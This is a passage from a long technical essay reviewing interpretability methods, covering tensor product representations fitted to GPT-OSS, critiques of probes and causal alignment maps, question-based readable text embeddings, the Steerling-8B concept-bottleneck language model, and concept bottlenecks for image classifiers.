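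These results depend on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues add to the method. Without it, a TPR can itself become a lookup table if the filler and role vectors are long enough. If each filler and each role has a vector with a 1 in its own slot and 0 everywhere else, W can assign any vector to each pairing. The penalty discourages this by pushing the fit to leave slots unused. McCoy and colleagues tested it on the full stops of three LLMs, using inputs with five unseen pairings, where a lookup table can score at most 1/120. Accuracy rose from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. The penalty can't create a pattern that the network lacks, as the failure on the random-vector network shows. But the scores of 0.00 show that a fit without the penalty can do very well on familiar pairings and still learn nothing that carries over to new ones.

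The exceptions are the standard Transformer that interleaves letters and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. The first is odd, because the same kind of network scored 1.0 on the lists that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the penalty, which contained two different unseen pairings. Perhaps the score depends on which pairings are missing. In arithmetic, the score on the tuning problems with two unseen pairings was 0.43, below the ceiling of 0.5. The data used for the fit lacked three of the ten digits in each position, which may have left too little to infer a pattern from. Or GPT-OSS may have a separate code for each digit in each position. The arithmetic edits are still evidence that its activations are sums of terms, but we don't know whether it composes each term from a digit and a position.

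A regular code also doesn't guarantee that a network can handle combinations missing from its training. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and Linzen in which networks whose training data contained "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that training might produce regular vectors only for the combinations that occur in it. Word vectors could behave like this, since they are entries in a table. Even if "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the vector for "queen" in a model trained on all four words, nothing in training would put the vector for "queen" there if that word were missing from the data.

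### A copy that works better than the original

The full-stop experiment on complex sentences raises a different doubt. The reader, which reconstructs the sentence, did better with TPRs than with the real vectors it was trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the TPRs.

McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors follow the two-way code only roughly. In their view, the reader learned to rely on that code because it was the best guide available, and it made mistakes where the code was noisy. The TPR then provided a clean version of the code. They connect this with an old argument in cognitive science. Eliminativists hold that networks make symbols unnecessary, except perhaps as a loose description of what the network does. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing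 one. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, which Smolensky put forward in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but never quite become them. They don't commit to a particular limit, but candidates include more training, larger networks and less noise.

They also cite the 0.903 average for edits as evidence that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic. This is weaker evidence than the full-stop result, since an edit can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the model would have made a mistake anyway.

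The TPR may describe a tidier network than GPT-OSS, because it is measurably inaccurate as a copy of the full-stop vectors. On at least a quarter of the sentences, the reader gets the TPR right and the real vector wrong, whereas a faithful copy would have reproduced those mistakes. The TPR is easier to read because it leaves out some of the detail in the real vectors.

Whether that loss matters depends on what the TPR leaves out. It could be noise, but McCoy and colleagues think it may well be useful, for example in combining strict structure with the fuzzier, statistical side of language. The reader only had to repeat words in order, so any information in the vector about meaning or plausibility would have looked like noise in this test. So I would be cautious about calling the real vectors a flawed version of the symbolic ones.

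The TPR seems to isolate and clean up the part of the vector that records word order, but the rest of the vector still needs to be explained.

### Four methods from one sum

Zhang and McCoy reason that if networks store TPRs, a fitted TPR should be enough to predict what other interpretability methods find, including methods designed without TPRs in mind. They fitted TPRs to small recurrent networks, embedding models and LLMs, and used these fits to construct versions of four standard methods.

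Additive analogies are the simplest case. Zhang and McCoy used the TPR alone to calculate how the activation should change when one digit in a list changes. Analogies that used this calculated difference were at least as accurate as those that used the network's own vectors.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as the subject of a sentence, from an activation. Researchers normally train one on labelled examples, but Zhang and McCoy built theirs by reversing W, unbinding the role, and comparing the result with the filler vectors. These probes largely matched the trained ones and did badly at the same positions in the list.

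For SAEs, Zhang and McCoy made one dictionary entry for each pairing of word and position. These autoencoders reconstructed activations with an average R² of 0.96, a little below the trained ones. The TPR fits to the LLMs were looser, and for these they report only that R² was above 0.60. The two results are compatible because an autoencoder starts from the real activation and can give each entry any strength, whereas a TPR has to produce the vector from three words, each either present or absent.

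The fourth method, activation patching, copies an activation from one prompt into another to locate the information that determines the answer. One prompt might begin "the linguist will see the student" and the other "the actor will see the student", and both end "the student will be seen by the", which the model has to complete. Zhang and McCoy calculated one prompt's activation from the other's by exchanging the terms for "linguist" and "actor", instead of running the model on both prompts. They did this at every layer and token, and the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three LLMs.

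One equation can usefully stand in for all four methods, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. All four add, subtract or linearly transform vectors, so they would also work on a network with an unrelated vector for each pairing. The fits could have described such a network too. In the patching experiment, the filler vectors had 128 numbers and the role vectors had 4, which is enough to memorise every pairing of 82 words with three positions. Zhang and McCoy also ran an exploratory test with held-out pairings, and the fits passed it. That test supports TPRs in particular more strongly than the agreement among the four methods does.

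### Would a wrong explanation pass the same tests?

Every result so far relies on a fit that a researcher set up with an answer in mind. Critics of probes raised this problem years ago. A powerful enough classifier can learn to work out a property itself, so we learn little about the network from the classifier's success. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider the dispute unresolved despite several proposed remedies, including one from Hewitt and Liang that controls for how much a probe can memorise. They then show that causal interventions have the same problem.

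In one method, the researcher writes down an algorithm and looks for its intermediate steps inside the network. A reversible function called an alignment map converts the activation into new coordinates, some of which should hold the value of a given step. If the researcher copies the values of those coordinates from the network's run on one input into its run on another, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Training adjusts the map to make this happen as often as possible.

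One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's intermediate step records the order in which the names appear. With a complex enough map, the interventions worked perfectly on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect alignment only when the model was fully trained. Under fairly mild assumptions, Sutter and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map aligns the two. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, but the experiments show that training can find maps that work on new examples.

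A TPR is on the safe side of this line because W is linear and the same filler and role vectors have to serve for every input. But these limits apply only once the role scheme is fixed, and a scheme can contain any amount of computation. A scheme with a separate role for every possible input would turn the TPR into a lookup table. The scheme for code execution has 3,771 roles and a parser that McCoy and colleagues wrote by hand. DISCOVER often fails, which is the best evidence that this freedom doesn't explain the results. For example, it failed with the numerous neighbour roles on letter lists and with unseen pairings in the random-vector network.

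Many different explanations can also fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 different subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate them in the network, all of which passed every intervention test.

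XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong, and the number of explanations fell when networks had to learn several functions at once. But the problem also occurs beyond toy tasks, since the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each one lets us predict and control the network, much as physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions.

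TPRs aren't unique either, as McCoy and colleagues accept. They aim to show that some TPR fits, and they leave open which one the network uses. Non-uniqueness therefore only slightly weakens the claim that activations are sums of filler-role terms. It weakens a specific claim such as "GPT-OSS represents passives with these 1,130 roles" more.

The newest objection is the most worrying for TPRs because it applies to linear maps. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a linear map to find an absurd rule in the language model Pythia-1b: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). Interventions using the map strongly affected the verb, even though the model does not follow this rule. The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that shifts the verb between singular and plural,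 and the map had learned to connect them.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in a case where the explanation was plausible. Other researchers had proposed that a model adding two-digit numbers might record whether to carry a 1. In Llama-3.1-8b, the trained map found a working "carry" feature, and copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that contained the feature only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model could be compensating for the loss, but it seems not to have been using the feature.

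DISCOVER has some protection against this because it is fitted only to match activations, without using the effects of edits. In both examples above, training rewarded the map for changing the output, which favored connecting an unused direction to one that steers the model. DISCOVER's term for "woman" minus its term for "man" estimates how the network's own activations differ between the two. If the model doesn't shift the verb towards the plural for women, that difference shouldn't contain such a shift, and the edit should leave "is" unchanged.

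The same property limits what the edits can show. When McCoy and colleagues change every affected token at every layer, they produce something close to what GPT-OSS would have computed from the edited prompt, so it isn't surprising that the model gives the matching answer. The edits do show that one term has the right effect whatever else is in the sentence, but the term may still include information that later layers ignore. A researcher could find out which parts the network needs by removing pieces of the description until the score drops. McCoy and colleagues describe this test but did not run it.

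## How well do lists of named properties work for language?

Recording only a sentence's words and their positions leaves out much of what a reader would say about it, such as that it is about food or that the writer is angry. A list of named properties can include this information, but someone has to choose the properties. Researchers have used lists of 29 to more than 33,000 properties for language, but only the longest concerns the inner workings of a language model.

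### Twenty-nine questions about a story

An embedding is a vector that represents a text. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that resemble a query. Most embeddings come from inside a neural network, and nobody can read them. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) build a readable embedding by asking an LLM yes/no questions about the text. If the questions are "Does the input mention time?" and "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", then "She ran home at noon" becomes [1, 1] and "He dislikes cheese" becomes [0, 0]. Training the embedding for a task means selecting the questions, without changing the LLM.

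The test used brain scans of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories while a scanner recorded activity in about 100,000 small regions of the brain, called voxels. The aim was to predict that activity from the story. GPT-4 wrote 674 candidate questions in response to six prompts, some of which asked it to use its knowledge of neuroscience and some of which showed it passages from the stories. Two smaller LLMs answered the questions about each stretch of ten words, and a linear model learned to predict brain activity from the answers. On two stories the linear model had not seen, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.116.

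The main baseline was Eng1000, which neuroscientists had developed for this purpose. Each of its 985 features measures how often words in the story occur near a particular other word. Benara and colleagues report that the questions did 26% better than Eng1000 on average, but a table in their paper gives averages of 0.114 for the questions and 0.097 for Eng1000, a difference of about 18%. The questions did 5% better than vectors from BERT, an older language model, and 7% worse than the best vectors from the LLaMA models.

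Most of the questions added little. For one of the three people, Benara and colleagues cut the list to 29 questions with a statistical method that discards redundant features. The correlation was then 0.122, compared with about 0.136 for the full set of questions and 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000. A person can read the 29 questions in a minute and look up where in the brain each one matters. For example, the question about whether a sentence describes a physical setting had high weights in areas already known to respond to places. The question about physical actions had its strongest weights on the right side of the brain, which earlier research gives little reason to expect, so this may be a new finding.

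The method takes a lot of compute because the LLM has to answer every question separately for every piece of text. To reduce this, Benara and colleagues trained one small model to reproduce the LLM's answers to all 674 questions in a single pass. The small model agreed with the LLM on 88.5% of answers, but its answers predicted brain activity almost as well as the LLM's (0.113 against 0.114). Each prediction draws on many answers, so individual mistakes matter less.

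Mistakes matter more to someone who wants to interpret the features, because a feature may not match its name even when the name was chosen in advance. Benara and colleagues tested several LLMs on 54 sets of labelled texts. The LLMs were fairly accurate on average but close to chance on "Is the input about math research?", because they also answered "yes" to texts from chemistry and other quantitative fields. The "math research" feature therefore recorded something more like "quantitative science".

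This experiment used questions to explain brain scans. Nobody fitted the 29 questions to a neural network's activations or put them in the network's place. Benara and colleagues suggest that such questions could help explain the representations inside LLMs, but showing this would require the separate tests of fit, substitution and intervention. The 7% advantage of the LLaMA vectors also suggests that they contain information relevant to the brain's response that none of the 674 questions covers.

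### Nearly ten thousand questions about anything

Yes/no questions did worse as a general-purpose representation of text. In a small search experiment by Benara and colleagues, 2,000 questions scored 0.45, while BM25, an old word-matching formula, scored 0.77. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, blame the choice of questions. They argue that an LLM that has only seen some example texts tends to write generic questions, and the answer is "yes" for too many texts.

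Their method, CQG-MBQA, generates questions by contrast:

1. An existing embedding model turns a large collection of texts into vectors, and a computer sorts these into 5,000 clusters of similar texts.
2. For each cluster, an LLM sees some texts from the cluster, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere. It has to write questions to which only the texts from the cluster answer "yes".
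3. The LLM answers these questions for a fresh sample of texts. The score of a question is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside it.
4. The computer keeps the questions with the highest scores and removes near-duplicates.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a cluster that contains whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" is too broad because it also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" picks out the cluster. That question is also informative about bats, which weren't among the examples.

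The result was a list of 9,614 questions. Sun and colleagues estimate that having a cheap LLM answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551. They instead collected LLM answers for about 1,000 articles per question and trained a small classifier for each question to predict the answer from the article's embedding, produced by a model called AnglE. This reduced the cost to about $41.

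The classifiers reproduced 96% of the LLM's answers, but most of the answers are "no", so a classifier that always predicted "no" would also score well. An example that Sun and colleagues print likely contains a mistake. Both texts in it report on the effects of cocoa or chocolate on blood pressure, but only one gets a "yes" to "Is there a discussion on the role of food in human health?"

They compared the embedding with opaque ones on three kinds of task: judging how similar two sentences are, finding the right document for a query, and grouping texts by topic. Each score below is an average over seven datasets, and the maximum is 100.

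| Embedding | Readable? | Similarity | Search | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | No | 85.93 | 59.80 | 42.11 |
| OpenAI | No | 82.31 | 61.91 | 43.07 |
| Sentence-BERT (newer version) | No | 80.02 | 51.36 | 38.87 |
| CQG-MBQA | Yes | 77.60 | 32.78 | 35.48 |
| Questions generated as in Benara and colleagues | Yes | 65.20 | 19.08 | 29.02 |
| BERT | No | 54.81 | 11.47 | 28.26 |

The contrastive questions did much better than the older kind, though there were about a thousand fewer of them. They came fairly close to good opaque embeddings on similarity but fell far behind on search, where even BM25 scored 48.03. This may be because search often depends on particular names and terms, and a fixed list of questions can't cover them all.

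The comparison with AnglE is also a rough substitution test, because the classifiers compute the answers from AnglE's vector and the answers are then used in its place. They keep about 90% of the vector's score on similarity but only 55% on search, so a list of almost ten thousand readable properties still loses a lot of the information in the vector. The test shows little about how AnglE arranges that information, because nobody rebuilt the vector from the answers.

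A list this long is also hard to use as an explanation. To see why the embedding treats two sentences as similar, a reader would have to look at every question whose answer is "yes" for both, an average of 449 questions, compared with 1,467 for the older kind of question. Stricter classifiers give fewer "yes" answers but make the embedding worse. Shortening the list to about 3,000 questions is a better option, because the similarity scores improve little beyond that number.

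### A list inside the model

The questions above describe texts but aren't part of a network. A concept bottleneck builds the list into the network, which scores each named concept and has to compute its output from those scores. If the layer that computes the output is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the scores. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification, where a short list may be enough. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the correct outputs.

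A general language model needs a list of properties that covers nearly everything people write about. The company Guide Labs built such a list for Steerling-8B, a language model it released in February 2026 with 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Guide Labs itself ran all the tests of Steerling-8B described below.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made the list. An LLM tagged 44 million short passages with free-form descriptions such as "video games" or "informational guide", producing 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, and an LLM then named each remaining group. The final list has 33,732 concepts, and a smaller model used it to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

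No person could check all of this, so Madsen and colleagues tested a sample. Nine people looked at the words most typical of each of 100 concepts and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% as incoherent or noisy. In a second test with 34 concepts, people rated the LLM's names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. The LLM therefore seems to be good at naming concepts, but it is less clear that a person would recognise every concept on the list. Some of the poor ratings may reflect a bad selection of words rather than a bad concept.

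In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a vector h, and the model computes a score for each possible token by multiplying h by a vector w that belongs to that token. Steerling-8B has an extra step between the two. A small network reads h and gives each named concept a value between 0 and 1. A second network does the same for about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which have no names and whose content emerges in training. Multiplying each value by the direction of its concept and adding up the results gives a named part k and a discovered part u. Whatever remains of h is the residual, ε = h − k − u. The score for a token is then

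score = k·w + u·w + ε·w.

In an invented example, the token "court" has a score of 6.0, with 2.0 from named concepts, 3.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The 2.0 splits into one number for each named concept, such as 1.2 for "legal procedure".

Guide Labs emphasises that this split is exact, but it would be exact for any language model and any list of directions, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. The three parts add up to h even if the concepts are meaningless. Whether the split is informative depends on how much the concepts contribute and whether they match their names, and both depend on training.

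Training adds up four penalties, known as losses, and tries to make the total small:

- The language modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of hidden tokens, as in other models that learn by filling in gaps.
- The concept loss penalises disagreement with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, while the model scores each token, so training first combines the token scores into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
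- The reconstruction loss pushes the discovered part to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. This keeps the residual small.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named part and the discovered part, so that they don't store the same information twice.

Madsen and colleagues also removed the residual at random during training so that the model couldn't depend on it too heavily. Early in training, they often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels. Otherwise the model might learn to encode extra information in a named score, a problem researchers call leakage.

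### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measure the role of the concepts with a quantity called concept contribution:

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|).

In the invented example this is 5.5/6.0, or 0.92. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876 before the final round of training, which teaches the model to follow instructions.

The published figure of 87.6% counts the contributions of discovered and named concepts to each prediction together, so we can't work out the named concepts' share from it. In the example, named concepts supply only a third of the score, and the result would still be 0.92 if they supplied none of it and the discovered concepts supplied 5.5. The model can use at most 32 named concepts and 128 discovered ones for any one token, but these caps don't limit how much either kind influences the prediction.

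Some of the discovered concepts make sense to people. Examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. But someone had to find and name these concepts after training, as with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, so they have the same labelling problem.

The measure can also exaggerate the role of the concepts, because it adds the absolute values of contributions even when they cancel out. Suppose the named part contributes 50, the discovered part −48 and the residual 4. The score is 6, and the residual could account for 4 of that, but the concept contribution is 98/102, or 0.96.

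The residual matters more than its share suggests. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it in smaller models, which by definition raises the concept contribution to 1, but the models got so much worse that the researchers kept it. This is the closest they come to a substitution test, and the explicit description fails it even with the unnamed concepts included. A stricter test would also remove the discovered, unnamed concepts and measure how well the model writes with named concepts alone.

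This result is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a version without a residual, so everything had to pass through named or discovered concepts. They trained models of three sizes with and without the concept module, for both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which fill in several hidden tokens together. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same either way, and they concluded that interpretability acts like a small "fixed tax". If so, removing the residual from the later version shouldn't have done much harm. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that the later version compresses its discovered concepts, so they can vary in only 256 independent directions. That is far fewer than the numbers in h, so the discovered concepts may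 be unable to replace the residual.

Interventions give more direct evidence about whether the concepts match their names. Madsen and colleagues took a version of the model from late in its main training and added the direction of one concept to its hidden vectors. An LLM then scored the model's text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written. They compared this intervention with describing the concept in the prompt, using 72 concepts.

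| Method | Concept present | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Concept direction added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Concept direction added, after extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding the direction clearly worked to some extent, since the concept almost never appeared otherwise. But the writing suffered, and roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model not having been trained with such edits. They added short training phases in which the model had to activate the inserted concept and give more probability to words typical of it. The scores in the last row, measured after these phases and other changes to the training, are better, but the combined score is still no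 higher than the earlier model reached with a prompt. These scores are also weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because by then it had been trained to respond to this kind of edit.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the more general objection that training internal scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. This can't be entirely right, because each concept's term goes directly into the token's score, and removing the term changes the score by a known amount. The objection is stronger for the model's other layers. The concept module comes after all of them, so it describes their output but not how they computed it. "Legal procedure" may raise the score of "court" because earlier layers had already determined that the text would be about a trial. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and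 say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

### Do the concepts improve with scale?

Researchers often expect larger models to be harder to interpret. Guide Labs reports the opposite for models with its concept module. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) and the technical report describe models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text with the same list of more than 33,000 concepts. For each of four properties they fitted a formula of the form

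m(P, D) = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β).

Here m is the measured property, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant e is the value m would approach with unlimited parameters and data, and α and β determine how quickly adding parameters and data helps. The sign depends on whether high or low values of m are better.

| Property | Improves mainly with |
|---|---|
| The model detects the named concepts that the labels say are present | Parameters |
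| The named and discovered parts stay uncorrelated | Parameters |
| Concepts, rather than the residual, account for the scores | Both |
| The words that a concept makes more likely match its name | Data |

Guide Labs suggests that a larger vector has more room to keep concepts apart, and that more training text makes the meaning of each concept clearer. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to balance the two, since a larger model leaves less computing power for training on more text.

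The losses reward something close to the first three properties, so it isn't very surprising that larger training runs do better on them. The fourth is more interesting because no loss in these experiments connected a concept's direction to particular words. The results don't contradict the usual expectation about ordinary models, which have no such module and no labels to learn from.

The predictions were tested on Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of the smaller concept models. The training budgets of those smaller models differed only by a factor of about 30. For such a large jump, a simpler formula based only on total computing power predicted the results well. It predicted a concept contribution of 0.915, and the actual value was 0.876. For the match between words and names, which an LLM judge rated from 1 to 5, it predicted 3.87, and the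 actual value was 3.77.

Steerling-8B's loss for correlation between named and discovered parts was 1.55, far worse than the 0.62 predicted by the formula that separates parameters from data. Guide Labs reports the result as better than predicted because it again uses the simpler formula, which predicted 2.16 but fits the small diffusion models much less well (R² of 0.75 against 0.94). Steerling-8B's main training run also shows that more data doesn't always help. The match between words and names peaked in the first third of the run and then declined slightly. The correlation between the two parts rose sharply in the last third, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to their training schedule.

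The module's share of the parameters shrinks with scale, because the list stays the same length while the rest of the model grows. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. Any loss of ability is harder to measure at full size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3. All six used at least twice as much computing power and differed in data and design, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts. The pairs of smaller models with and without the module are a fairer comparison. As computing power increased, the models with the module improved at least as quickly as those without it, though Madsen and colleagues think this is partly because a list of this length handicaps the smallest models.

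### Building a model around a list and explaining an existing one

McCoy and colleagues fitted filler-role descriptions to GPT-OSS, which was not designed to use those roles. Their descriptions were therefore hypotheses about the model that could have been wrong, and several of the role schemes they tried were wrong. The concepts in Steerling-8B, by contrast, are part of its design. If it detects "legal procedure" reliably, its training has worked, but this is no evidence that GPT-OSS or any other ordinary model has such a concept.

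Building the list into the model does have advantages. Méloux and colleagues found that many different explanations can fit the same network equally well. Madsen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing the list in advance, so that two training runs produce models with the same named concepts. They can also read each concept's effect on a score from the model's own arithmetic, without training a separate probe. But naming a concept in advance doesn't determine what its vector will represent after training, so a built-in concept needs the same tests of meaning as one found afterwards.

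Steerling-8B also suggests how well a list might work for an ordinary model. Its training rewards it for using 33,732 named concepts, yet it still needs the discovered concepts and the residual. A model trained without this reward seems unlikely to fit the same list better. Researchers could test this directly, because Guide Labs made the list from text before training any model on it. They could label a set of texts with the concepts, fit a direction for each concept to an existing model's activations, and run the substitution test.

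## Does the approach carry over to images?

When McCoy and colleagues described GPT-OSS's prompts, they could take the fillers straight from the text. A photograph reaches a network as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, with no words in it, so someone has to choose a vocabulary, and a person or program has to decide which words apply to each image.

### Choosing the words

One option is to pay people to label the concepts in each image. In CUB, the standard test set, online workers recorded which of 312 attributes, such as a curved beak, appeared in each of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) used 112 of these attributes to train networks that first predicted the attributes in a photograph and then identified the species from those predictions alone. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

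Few other image collections have such labels, so in most later work a language model writes the list and another model, often CLIP, determines which entries apply to each image. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained on 400 million images with their captions. Both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. Training pushed each image's vector towards that of its own caption, so the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector indicates how well the text fits the image. This similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

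*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such a method for chest X-rays. GPT-4o proposes concepts, and a program discards those that are too long, nearly identical to the diagnosis or to each other, or not similar enough to any training image. A version of CLIP for medical images then scores every X-ray for each remaining concept, and clustering divides the scores into "present" and "absent".

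### A CLIP vector as a sum of words

CLIP's shared space also lets us write an image's vector as a sum of word vectors. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) does this with a vocabulary of 15,000 terms: the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out, this vocabulary is fixed, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary.

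Let z be the image's vector, and let C be a matrix whose columns are the word vectors. SpLiCE finds the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The first term is the squared distance between the sum and the image's vector. The second penalizes the total weight, which leaves most words with a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose the vocabulary is just "dog", with the vector (1, 0), and "beach", with the vector (0, 1), and the image's vector is (0.97, 0.24). Because the word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the best weight for each word is the matching number in the image's vector minus λ, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.25, "dog" gets 0.72 and "beach" gets 0. With λ = 0.1, "beach" gets 0.14. Real word vectors are not all perpendicular, so the computer has to find all the weights together.

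CLIP also places image and text vectors in separate regions of the space, so a sum of raw word vectors can't come close to an image vector. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, and rescale the results to length 1. They add the image average back at the end. They rule out negative weights because a concept such as "tiger" has no clear opposite. Allowing negative weights brought the sums slightly closer to the original vectors, but the words with those weights often named things that weren't in the picture.

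To measure what survives, Bhalla and colleagues put the sum in place of CLIP's image vector and chose the class whose description, such as "A photo of a dog", had the most similar vector. These are the accuracies with 20 to 35 words per image:

| Dataset | CLIP's own vector | Sum of words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

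With 512 words, the sums matched or slightly exceeded CLIP's accuracy on three other datasets, including ImageNet (0.552 for both). But CLIP's vector has only 512 numbers, so a description that long doesn't simplify it.

The sums are much less accurate as copies of the vectors. By cosine similarity, they were often no closer to the originals than sums built from 15,000 random vectors, although they did far better than the random sums at classification. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is "noise" unrelated to an image's meaning. That may be partly right, but classification only tests for information that separates the classes. A description could leave out the number and position of the dogs and still be enough to classify the image as "dog".

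Some of the drop in accuracy comes from the vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are species and breeds such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, but an explanation that identifies a merganser by the concept "merganser" isn't very informative.

Changing the weights has some of the effects that their words imply. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for pictures of faces, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. But the words describe CLIP's vector for a picture, which may not match what the picture shows. "Doll" was among the top words for ImageNet's kimono class, although all the photographs showed real people.

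### Bottlenecks with machine-written concepts

A concept bottleneck determines the classifier's answer, unlike SpLiCE, which describes a vector that CLIP has already produced. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They generated the concepts with GPT-3 and trained the bottleneck on scores from CLIP, so nobody had to label the images with concepts by hand. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues introduced a language-guided version, VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check whether each concept appears in the image.

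Accuracy alone is a poor basis for comparing these models, since a prediction that adds up hundreds of small contributions is hard to understand. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore compare them at an equal number of contributing concepts. This is the number needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class's score, ignoring signs. If the contributions are 5, 3, −1.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the three largest cover 9.7, so the number is 3. With an average of five, the accuracies (in %) were:

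| Classifier | CUB (birds) | ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Label-free | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Language-guided, modified | 69.12 | 64.55 | Too costly to run |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

The method in the last row takes its concepts from the unrestricted network rather than from a language model's general knowledge. De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, and GPT-4.1 names each entry after looking at example images. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images according to the name, and the bottleneck learns to predict those labels instead of using the entry itself, because the name is only a guess at what the entry represents. At $0.16 per concept, the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost roughly $420. Starting from the network avoids concepts that a camera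 can't capture, such as "warm to the touch", which language models listed for skin lesions.

*AnyBottle* (2026) nearly closes the remaining gap on six smaller datasets. Its bottlenecks match the unrestricted network on most of them, come within two points on two others, and beat it on flowers. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer concepts give 90% of the full list's accuracy. One of these three, Imagenette, has only ten classes, so this doesn't show that such short lists would work for ImageNet.

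### Random words do nearly as well

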